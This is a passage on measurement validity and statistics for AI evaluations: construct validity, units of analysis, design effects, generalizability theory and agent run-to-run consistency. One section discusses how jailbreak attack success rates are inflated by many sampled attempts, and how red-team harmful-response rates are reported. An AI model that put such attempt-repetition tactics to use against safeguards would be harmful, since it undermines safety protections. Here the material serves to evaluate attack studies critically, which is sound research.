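The claim that the model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook also requires criterion validity, which here means evidence that scores on the olympiad problems predict scores on the textbook questions. Salaudeen and colleagues consider the claim reasonable because olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. That premise is doubtful, since the olympiad is for school students and its problems don't require university mathematics. A researcher can test the claim by giving several models both sets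 of problems and checking whether the scores correlate, or by simply giving this model the textbook questions.

A claim about mathematical reasoning needs construct validity, for which Salaudeen and colleagues want three further things:

- Scores on different parts of the test should relate to each other as a theory of reasoning predicts (structural validity).
- The scores should agree with other measures of reasoning, such as experts' assessments (convergent validity).
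- The scores should not simply follow something else, such as memorisation or verbal fluency (discriminant validity).

Olympiad results are even weaker evidence that a model reasons at the level of a human expert, because such reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which olympiads test very little. A model may have all of these, but showing that it does would require other evidence. Proving important new theorems, for example, would be much better evidence of expert mathematical reasoning than solving any number of olympiad problems.

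Salaudeen and colleagues also apply the framework to GPQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. They consider only the evidence in the original GPQA paper. It gives fair support to the claim that a high-scoring model can answer questions of this type, although some subfields may be missing. The paper has no comparison with, say, real graduate exams to support the claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general. It also doesn't show how much of a high score comes from reasoning and how much from knowing the facts, which a claim about general reasoning ability would require. Later studies could supply the missing evidence without changing the benchmark's questions.

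To judge whether a test measures reasoning, researchers need to know what else should correlate with reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl called a map of such relationships a nomological network. Psychologists have spent a century finding out which abilities correlate in people, but Salaudeen and colleagues point out that no explicit network of this kind exists for AI, and borrowing the human one would be risky. A person who does well in a mathematics exam can probably handle large numbers, but a language model that does well may not. Until researchers have a network for models, claims about things they can measure directly will be much easier to defend than claims about constructs such as reasoning.

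Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), by members of the same team, reduces the framework to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Answering the third takes nearly all of the work. For example, accurate arithmetic is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

### Defining what the labellers looked for

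Two people can accept the 10% and still mean different things by "misleading". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI have the same measurement problems as social scientists and should borrow their methods. They propose a framework with four levels, adapted from one that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. In the running example the levels would be:

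1. The background concept, which is everything people associate with the word "misleading", including false statements, selective facts, a tone that is too confident, and an intention to deceive.
2. The defined concept (Wallach and colleagues call it "systematized"), such as "a response is misleading if an ordinary reader would probably come away with a false belief about what the prompt asked".
3. The instrument, which consists of the written instructions, the five labellers and the three-out-of-five rule.
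4. The measurements, which are the 5,000 marks and the 10%.

Mistakes can enter between any two levels. The definition may leave out something important, the instructions may not fit the definition, or the labellers may not follow the instructions. The reviewer who calls the model dishonest makes a different mistake. The definition above covers what readers end up believing, but the reviewer interprets the 10% using the everyday word, which also implies intention. More careful labelling would not fix this, because nobody measured intention.

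Separating the levels also makes disagreements easier to settle. If a critic says the 10% is too high because the labellers marked harmless simplifications, the company can ask whether the critic objects to the definition or thinks the labellers misapplied it. Customers and lawyers may have useful views on the definition even if they know nothing about labelling, but someone has to reread the responses to check whether the labellers applied it correctly.

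*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from an overlapping group at Microsoft Research, specifies the rest of the claim just as carefully. It writes every measurement task as a sentence with four blanks: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. The company might fill these in as the share of misleading content in 1,000 responses from the model's ordinary conversations with customers.

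Filling in the last blank can show that the test prompts don't match the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team that wants to know how often a search assistant produces stereotypes in typical use. If the team tests it with prompts from people trying to provoke it, they will vastly overestimate the rate. The team also needs to decide whether to judge each response alone or with its prompt, because a response can look misleading by itself but be harmless if the prompt asked for an April Fools' story.

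Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no guidance on interpreting the results or making decisions based on them. Kane's approach is stronger there because it requires separate evidence for the decision. But someone could build a careful argument in Kane's style around an undefined word, so it makes sense to settle the definition first.

### Wording the result

All of this should affect the sentence that the reviewer writes. The company's result could appear in three forms.

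| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Narrow | "At least three of our five labellers marked 100 of 1,000 responses misleading. The responses came from version 2 of the model, which answered each of 50 prompts 20 times." |
| Medium | "We estimate that about 10% of version 2's responses to questions like these are misleading by our definition, with a 95% interval of 4% to 21%." |
| Unsupported | "The model is dishonest." |

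The company's records are enough to support the narrow form of the claim. The medium form also requires an expert's check that roughly confirms the marks, and prompts that are a fair sample of the questions the claim covers. The interval applies when the misleading responses all come from five prompts, and it would be narrower if they were spread evenly across prompts. Nothing in the table of marks supports the last form, although further research might.

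Checking the verb is a good way to find a claim that goes beyond its evidence. Writing that the labellers "marked" answers as misleading reports what happened. Writing that the answers "are misleading" endorses the labellers' verdict, and writing that the model "is dishonest" attributes a character to it. "The model misleads users one time in ten" omits the model version, the prompts, the definition of misleading and the uncertainty, though it sounds like a plain restatement of the result.

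Official advice on the subject is still provisional. In January 2026 NIST released a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the draft advises evaluators to make qualified claims and not to generalise beyond what a benchmark was intended to cover. NIST took comments until the end of March and does not appear to have published a final version. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued guidance that builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the draft. This guidance helps evaluators run a benchmark but does not cover how to interpret the results.

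In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers ask NIST to add some qualifications, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models in which they gave AI agents each task five times. The same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another under identical conditions, so the researchers want evaluators not to present a single run as proof of a dependable ability. They also want claims to specify whether a person will supervise the system, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work someone checks but not for a system that acts alone. Anyone who claims that "version 2 is accurate enough to use" should therefore say how people will use it.

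A carefully worded claim is of limited help if people then repeat the score without it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching the context to the score in a standard form. The project's website gathers more than 100,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and shows what information is missing, who reported each score, and whether other reports agree. It also records exactly what a score refers to. In the paper's example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

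The collection shows how little of this context people usually publish. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum response length. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for was available, though even a fully documented benchmark can be a bad one. They could rarely compare reports, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

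Each benchmark's page has three short notes for readers who are not researchers, giving what the benchmark measures, its main caveat, and its intended use. For the company's marks, the first note could read "how often most of five labellers marked a response to one of 50 prompts misleading". The caveat would be that nobody has checked the marks against the facts, and the intended use would be choosing responses to rewrite. The manager and the reviewer would both see from the last note that they were proposing a new use and were responsible for finding the evidence for it.

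## Matching the unit scored to the unit judged

The company's labellers scored responses, but the reviewer wants to judge a model. Even if every score is right, a figure that is true of the responses may be false of the model. Assuming that it applies to both is a unit-of-analysis error, and people make this error in both directions. Universities committed the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member, when they judged single papers by a journal's average. The reviewer may be committing the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole.

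### From a group to its members

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist William Robinson compared foreign birth with illiteracy in the 1930 US census. Among individuals, the correlation was +0.12 (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship). About 9.9% of immigrants aged ten or over were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. Across the states, however, the correlation was −0.53, meaning that states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have a smaller share of illiterate people. Someone with only the state figures might wrongly conclude that immigrants read better than people born in the country.

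The signs differ because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were unusually literate. In 2011 other researchers found that Robinson had used the wrong state data and corrected the state-level correlation from −0.53 to −0.46, so the signs still differ.

State percentages can't settle the question because they don't show how many of the immigrants are illiterate. If 10% of a state's people are immigrants and 5% of its people are illiterate, all of the illiterate people could be immigrants, or none of them could be. Grouping also tends to make correlations stronger, since averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. In Robinson's other example, the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.20 among individuals, 0.77 among states and 0.95 among nine large regions.

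The psychologist Edward Thorndike had made the same argument in 1939, using invented data on intelligence and living space in twelve city districts. *The ecological fallacy*, a web page that reworks those data, finds a correlation of exactly 0 within every district, 0.45 across all residents, and 0.91 across the district averages.

Language models can produce the same pattern. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, and we split each model's answers into the 50 shortest and the 50 longest.

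| Model | Average length | Correct among the 50 shortest | Correct among the 50 longest | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 words | 21 | 19 | 40% |
| B | 400 words | 32 | 28 | 60% |
| C | 800 words | 42 | 38 | 80% |

Across the three models, length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.98, but within each model, the longer answers are slightly less accurate. A user who trusts model C's long answers more than its short ones is therefore mistaken. The table gives a developer no reason to make model C write more, but it doesn't show that doing so would be harmful either, because harder questions may lead to answers that are both longer and more often wrong.

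A pattern across models can reverse within each model, so neither pattern should be inferred from the other. *DOoM* (2025) tested models on olympiad problems in mathematics and physics, and those that generated more tokens (word fragments) tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that within nearly every model, wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones.

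Later evidence is more mixed. On the hard Korean questions of *KAIO* (2025), most models showed no detectable difference in length between correct and wrong answers, but GPT-5's correct answers were longer, averaging 8,807 tokens against 5,532 for its wrong ones. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), accuracy fell with length for some models and was roughly flat for others.

Comparing runs on the same task removes the effect of task difficulty. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, compared runs this way. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time, though this comparison mixes runs by different models.

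The pattern across models isn't universal either. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, gave 27 models 191 tasks that required tools for work such as reading documents and doing calculations. The stronger versions of a company's models usually called the tools less often than the weaker ones. In every model, failed runs also took more calls than successful ones, so fewer calls generally went with better performance both across models and across runs of the same model.

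Agreement between graders also depends on whether they are compared on whole models or on single responses. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three language models grade the writing of 32 others. The graders ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual responses had an average correlation of only 0.72. These are different kinds of correlation, so the size of the gap is approximate. We should still expect a gap, because averaging over 100 prompts cancels much of the graders' disagreement and the models ranged from very weak to strong. Near-perfect agreement on a ranking of models is therefore weak evidence that the same graders can decide which of two similar responses is better.

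### From the parts to the whole

Suppose two customers ask a model which of two good phones to buy. One mentions liking the first phone, the other mentions liking the second, and the model recommends each customer the phone they already like. A labeller who reads either response alone may rightly mark it "not misleading". They would have to read both to see that the model may be telling people what they want to hear.

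Consistency, variety and a lean towards one side of a dispute are properties of a set of responses. The company could collect another 5,000 marks on single responses and still learn nothing about these properties. Part of a response may also have a fault that the whole response does not, as when one sentence states a common misconception and the next corrects it.

Some properties do carry over. If every response is shorter than 100 words, so is the average response. But anyone who makes the inference has to explain why it works for the property in question, and the reviewer has not yet done so for dishonesty.

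A relationship that holds within each model can also fail to hold between models. Someone who knew only that longer answers are worse within each model in the table might choose model A, which gives the shortest answers but is the least accurate of the three. Epidemiologists call this the individualistic fallacy. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes how Robinson's warning led many epidemiologists to believe that results for individuals are always closer to the truth than results for groups. That is an overcorrection, because people need results for whatever they are judging, whether they are choosing between models or deciding if they should believe a particular answer.

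### Rates per attempt and rates of at least one

Suppose a model that works on people's computers deletes a file it should have kept in 2% of independent runs. Each run then has a 98% chance of going well, and the chance of at least one deletion in 50 runs is

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.64, or 64%

Both figures are correct. A person who starts a single run needs to know the 2% chance of a deletion in that run. A company that starts 50 runs a day needs to know the 64% chance of at least one deletion that day if a single deletion would be a disaster. If deletions are merely expensive, the company needs the expected number, which is one a day.

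The calculation assumes that every run carries the same risk. Suppose instead that the model always deletes the file on one task out of 50 and never on the other 49, so the average is still 2%. The chance of at least one deletion is then 2% if we pick one task at random and run it 50 times, but 100% if we run each task once. An at-least-once rate means little unless its source also gives the number of attempts and what they had in common.

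Published safety results often mix the two kinds of rate. Researchers who test whether people can get a model to comply with harmful requests usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests that succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. In one study they examined, a new method had a success rate of 89% on one model and an older method had 31%. The study's researchers judged one response to each request for the older method, but for the new one they generated 392 responses to each request, used a program to pick the most promising, and judged that one.

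Chouldechova and colleagues treat the 89% as roughly the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, that chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or 98%. They liken the study to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell by comparing the 89% with the 31%.

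The 98% applies to one request. A request with no chance of success will still fail after 392 attempts, so the overall rate depends on how many requests have at least a small chance. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues varied how a model picked its words. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the at-least-once rate over 49 attempts rose under some of them because more requests had a small chance of success.

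They also tested a model with no attack method, giving it 160 requests, many of them fairly harmless, 50 times each. It complied at least once with 83% of them. An earlier study had used the same requests to compare 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 attempts, and the best reached 88%. The graders differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that method's apparent success may come from the number of attempts. An at-least-once rate is the right measure when an attacker can keep trying, as long as every method gets the same number of tries. Even then, grader errors can distort the comparison, as the same paper shows.

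Sometimes readers can't work out the rate they need. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases, or 1.2% of prompts, in which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It didn't report the rate per response, which matters more to users because they receive responses. That rate could be anywhere from 0.24% (4 of 1,640), if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if all five responses were harmful each time.

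### Repeated responses and the design effect

Repeating a prompt 20 times also makes a result look more certain than it is. If a model gives a misleading response to a prompt once, it will probably do so again, so the second response adds less information than a response to a new prompt would. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one street. They correct for it with the design effect, a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

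design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses to each prompt and ρ is the correlation between the marks given to responses to the same prompt. The formula follows from the variance of an average. If a single mark has variance σ², the average of m independent marks has variance σ²/m. If each mark instead has correlation ρ with each of the m − 1 others, the variance of the average is σ²/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The design effect is the ratio of this variance to σ²/m, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

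Suppose ρ is 0.3 in the running example. Overall, 10% of responses are misleading, but if one response to a prompt is misleading, the chance that another response to that prompt is misleading is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37%. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 1,000 responses carry as much information as 1,000/6.7, or about 149, independent ones. The standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) rises from 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from about 8–12% to about 5–15%. If the correlation were 1, all 20 responses to each prompt would have the same result, and the 1,000 responses would carry only as much information as 50 independent ones.

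The company could have learned more from the same number of responses by using more prompts.

| Prompts | Responses to each | Design effect | Worth in independent responses | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 149 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 270 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.9 |

Collecting 40 responses to each of the original 50 prompts would double the cost but raise the equivalent number of independent responses only from 149 to 157. The responses to one prompt are never worth more than 1/ρ independent responses, or 3.3 here. The limit can be much lower. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Repeats are still useful to the engineer,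 who wants to know which prompts cause trouble and how often.

The assumed correlation of 0.3 is close to the one measured in *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026). Żatuchin asked four models 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in a certain city, five times each. Responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones. On nine questions asked in both English and a local language, the models named a person in 36.7% of the English responses and 15.6% of the local-language ones. After the correction for repeats, even a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard.

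The correction doesn't always change the conclusion. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, first treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. They held only about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, so the published intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been. The main effects still had the same direction in an analysis by prompt.

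Prompts may also be related to each other. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and a model that gets one of them right usually gets the others right too. The correlation between questions on the same rule is about 0.9, which gives a design effect of about 40 and widens the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. Graders can be related in the same way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI graders made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent ones.

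The company can avoid the formula by first calculating the percentage of misleading responses for each prompt, then treating the 50 percentages as its data. If their standard deviation is 17.4 points, the standard error is 17.4/√50, or 2.5 points, as before. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reviews the statistical advice and recommends averaging by item. It says the more elaborate corrections usually need at least about 50 groups and tend to understate the error with fewer. When no difference exists, a comparison of 11 to 20 models, with each model as a group, would find a "significant" one 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

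### A procedure for choosing the unit

1. Name the unit in the claim. "The model misleads in 10% of cases" leaves open whether a case is a response, a prompt, a conversation or a customer. "Model" can be ambiguous too, because a model that carries out long tasks runs inside other software. In *SWE-Marathon*, GPT-5.5 typically used 0.4 million tokens per run with one such program and 4.8 million with another, so a figure for token use describes the model and the program together.

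2. Count the independent units of that kind. For a claim about version 2's responses to similar prompts, the company has 50 prompts. For a claim about how labellers in general would mark these responses, it has five labellers, and for a claim about the models it builds, it has one model. Attempts that build on each other count as one. As Kaur points out, a tester who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial.

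3. Choose how to combine the scores before seeing them. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to fix the unit of analysis when they design a study. Suppose 22 of the company's 50 prompts produced at least one misleading response, and three produced mostly misleading ones. The company could then report that 10% of responses are misleading, that 44% of prompts can produce a misleading response, or that 6% of prompts usually do. A critic would be tempted to choose the 44% and the sales department the 6%. If the company writes down its choice in advance and publishes the count for each prompt, readers can check the headline figure and calculate the others themselves.

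## Estimating how far a model's score depends on the items, prompts and graders chosen

The company's 10% comes from one set of 50 prompts, one wording of each prompt and one group of five labellers. Other equally reasonable choices would have produced a somewhat different figure. Generalizability theory is a set of methods for estimating how much the figure might have differed, and for planning a test whose result depends less on such choices. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book. People who test students have been its main users, but researchers now apply it to AI models.

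### Separating the model from the conditions of the test

An analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which is what the scores are meant to distinguish, such as the models in a ranking. The analyst then lists the conditions that could have been different, such as the items, the wording of the prompts and the graders, and decides which alternatives would have been equally acceptable. Statistics can't settle which ones are, as Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on the method. For example, reordering the criteria in a grading instruction only rewords the test, but adding a criterion makes it a different test.

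As the emoji study showed, a grader who prefers a particular model's style can change a ranking, while one who is equally strict with every model doesn't. Model-by-grader variance is the variance from such preferences. Model-by-item variance arises because each model is unusually good at some items, and model-by-wording variance arises because each model does better with some phrasings than others.

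The generalizability coefficient is the signal variance divided by the signal variance plus the error variance:

G = M / (M + I/n<sub>i</sub> + W/n<sub>w</sub> + R/n<sub>g</sub>)

M is the variance between models, which is the signal. I, W and R are the model-by-item, model-by-wording and model-by-grader variances, and n<sub>i</sub>, n<sub>w</sub> and n<sub>g</sub> are the numbers of items, wordings and graders. This is the reliability ratio of classical test theory with the error split by source. (The full formula has further terms for combinations, such as one grader's reaction to one model's answer to one item.)

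Suppose a pilot study with scores from 0 to 1 finds a variance between models of 0.010, so that models typically differ from the average by √0.010, or 10 percentage points. The model-by-item variance is 0.12, the model-by-wording variance 0.002 and the model-by-grader variance 0.003. With 200 items, one wording and one grader, the error variance is

0.12/200 + 0.002 + 0.003 = 0.0056

and the coefficient is 0.010/0.0156, or 0.64. A decision study repeats this calculation for designs that nobody has tried yet.

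| Items | Wordings | Graders | Error variance | Coefficient | Smallest detectable difference between two models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.0056 | 0.64 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.66 | 20 |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 0.0041 | 0.71 | 18 |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 0.0036 | 0.74 | 17 |
| 200 | 4 | 3 | 0.0021 | 0.83 | 13 |

The last column is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). The scores of two equally good models would differ by more than this 5% of the time.

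Collecting ten times as many items barely helps, because items were already a small part of the error. Even with infinitely many items, the coefficient would be 0.010/0.015, or 0.67. Using four wordings and three graders helps much more and need not require extra marks. The company could use each wording for 50 of the 200 items and give each grader a third of the responses, as long as it does the same for every model. By this formula the coefficient would still be 0.83, because the improvement comes from using different wordings and graders rather than from collecting more marks.

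The coefficient also depends on which models are in the comparison. If they typically differed from the average by 4 points instead of 10, the variance between them would be 0.0016, and the best design in the table would have a coefficient of only 0.43. The smallest detectable difference would still be 13 points, which makes it the more useful figure for choosing between two models with similar scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes an extreme case in which a benchmark can have a high coefficient across all models but be useless for separating the best ones, because they get nearly everything right.

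### Decision studies with real and simulated graders

Real benchmarks have the same kind of ceiling as the example. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 marks that nine AI graders gave to 42 systems (14 models, each set up in three ways). For MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions, the coefficient with a single grader could not exceed 0.60, however many questions were used. The nine graders included one deliberately weak model and one outdated one. Restricting the analysis to the six current graders raised the ceiling to 0.80 for MT-Bench and to between 0.83 and 0.93 for the other three sets of questions. The ceiling therefore depends partly on which graders an evaluator is willing to accept, which few papers report.

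The smallest difference these benchmarks could detect at their usual length ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, according to the nine-grader estimates. Anand also collected 60 improvements from published papers, and the median was 0.28 points.

Changing the grading method helped more than adding graders. On the same prompts, replacing a general instruction with MT-Bench's instruction, which includes a ten-point scale and reference answers, cut the number of graders needed for a coefficient of 0.8 from 18 to 3. Asking graders which of two responses was better, instead of scoring each separately, raised the single-grader ceiling to 0.986, but the graders then tended to favour the response they saw first.

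Human graders can limit a comparison just as severely. In the emoji study by Sadab and Sakhawat, the coefficient was only 0.336, and Claude 3 Haiku could come first or last depending on which speaker the researchers left out.

Evaluators often check a grader by running it again on the same responses, but this doesn't show how much the scores depend on the choice of grader or the wording of its instructions. Kishore simulated three AI graders that rated 120 written requests by language learners, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. The object of measurement was the learner's request. Repeated ratings by one grader with one wording agreed closely, with a typical Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But the coefficient for a single rating was 0.74 when other graders and wordings were treated as equally acceptable. Averaging five runs of the same combination raised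 it to 0.78, while averaging four ratings, one for each pairing of two graders with two wordings, raised it to 0.88. Because the data are invented, they illustrate the method but are not evidence of how real graders behave.

Messing's safety study found a similar pattern in real data. Three AI graders marked each response using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its words) and eight repeats. This produced 50,760 verdicts for about $12. Disagreement between graders about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variance in single verdicts, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The decision study predicted that three wordings and three graders would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Using three graders with all five wordings and eight repeats would cost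 120 times as much as the simplest design and cut the error by only another 3%.

The best use of a budget was different for MMLU, the multiple-choice test in the same paper. Messing halved the error at the same cost by spending first on more questions and then on more wordings. A pilot study is worthwhile because the main source of error varies so much between kinds of test.

Leaving out these sources also makes published intervals too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but in Messing's simulations the usual intervals did so 80% of the time for the safety verdicts and 49% for ratings of political ideology. Accounting for all the sources raised both figures to 93%.

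A developer can also exploit the variation. In another of the simulations, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported only the best gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale through luck alone. Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published only the highest score.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The choice of items is a source of error only when a claim extends beyond the items tested. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's performance on a fixed set of questions its benchmark accuracy, and its performance on all similar questions its generalized accuracy. Estimates of the two are often nearly the same, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain.

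Suppose two models answer 100 questions 50 times each and average 64% and 60%. The 95% interval for the difference in benchmark accuracy, which covers only these 100 questions, is about 2 to 6 points, so the first model is better on them. But its lead will vary from question to question. If the standard deviation of the lead is 30 points, the standard error for the difference in generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions too, is 30/√100, or 3 points. That 95% interval runs from −2 to 10 points, so the models may not differ in generalized accuracy.

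NIST reports that some pairs of models can differ in this way on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Its study of 22 models also used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, which has questions in several languages. Many evaluators calculate an interval from the spread of results across questions. NIST finds that this method is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy much too wide.

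Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a simple equation for the chance P that a model answers a question correctly:

log (P / (1 − P)) = θ − β + γ

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty and γ is how much better or worse the model does on that question than its ability would predict. The analyst assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve, estimates the curve from the benchmark's questions, and uses it to predict results on new questions. If the assumptions hold, the intervals for generalized accuracy are narrower than those from simpler methods. The analyst can separate γ from chance variation only if each model answers each question more than once.

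The difficulty estimates show that chemistry questions were the hardest part of GPQA-Diamond for the 22 models. The question writers' own difficulty ratings were a poor guide to how hard the questions were for the models. The writers may have misjudged the questions, or different questions may be hard for people and for models.

A mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST used this to find the difference between table problems and logic questions in BIG-Bench Hard. An AI model that averages 83% could fail the same 17 questions out of 100 every time, have an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, or fall somewhere between these extremes.

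### How consistent agents are from run to run

If an AI agent that acts without supervision always fails on the same tasks, its users can find those tasks and give them to someone else. They can't do so if it fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks. They used GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts online, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that others had checked for errors.

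They scored the consistency of each task's outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five identical outcomes give a score of 1, a four-to-one split gives 0.36 and a three-to-two split gives 0.04. Agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87 in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results. A score of 0.85 could mean that an agent had the same outcome in all five runs on 77% of tasks and a four-to-one split on the rest. The least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for consistency, because repeated failure on a task also counts as consistent.

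An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The corrected formula slightly overstates consistency if we read it as a long-run tendency. With five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average rather than 0.

Accuracy rose steadily between the models of early 2024 and those of mid-2026, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in their overall measure of reliability, which includes how well an agent predicts its own failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but some did much worse when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. The agent most sensitive to rewording kept only 76% of its usual accuracy. These results come from two benchmarks,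 each run with one set of supporting software, and the researchers warn that other software could give quite different results.

When a model's results on single tasks vary between runs, its overall score can vary too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model pick the most likely word every time, did not remove the variation, partly because of rounding and the way servers process requests together. If a new model beats an old one by 2 or 3 points in a single run of each, the difference may be due to chance.

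One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. If it had always solved the same tasks, all three figures would be 34.4%. If every task had carried the same 34.4% chance, it would have solved 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. The agent fell between these extremes, solving some tasks reliably and many others only when chance favored it.

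### When a fixed benchmark score is enough

A score on a fixed benchmark is enough when its questions are the only ones that matter for the decision. For example, a developer may want to know whether a new version still passes the same 300 tests as the old one, or a company may run a chatbot that answers only 50 standard questions. In both cases the choice of questions adds no error, and asking them repeatedly is a good use of the budget.

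The same applies to graders. If one panel will do all the grading, its tastes become part of what the scores are meant to measure. In Kishore's simulation, with four wordings and one run, treating the three graders as the only ones of interest raised the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. However, the scores then show only what this panel thinks, not what any competent grader would think.

Claims that go beyond the items, wordings and graders tested rest on assumptions that evaluators can only partly check. The main assumption is that those tested are like a random sample from the ones the claim covers, but benchmark makers rarely sample this way.

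The usual statistical models also assume that questions are unrelated once we know an AI model's ability, and that the AI models are independent of one another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that some questions remained related even after accounting for ability, and that many entries were variants of a few base models. Treating these variants as independent makes the results look too precise, as does treating repeated responses to one prompt that way.

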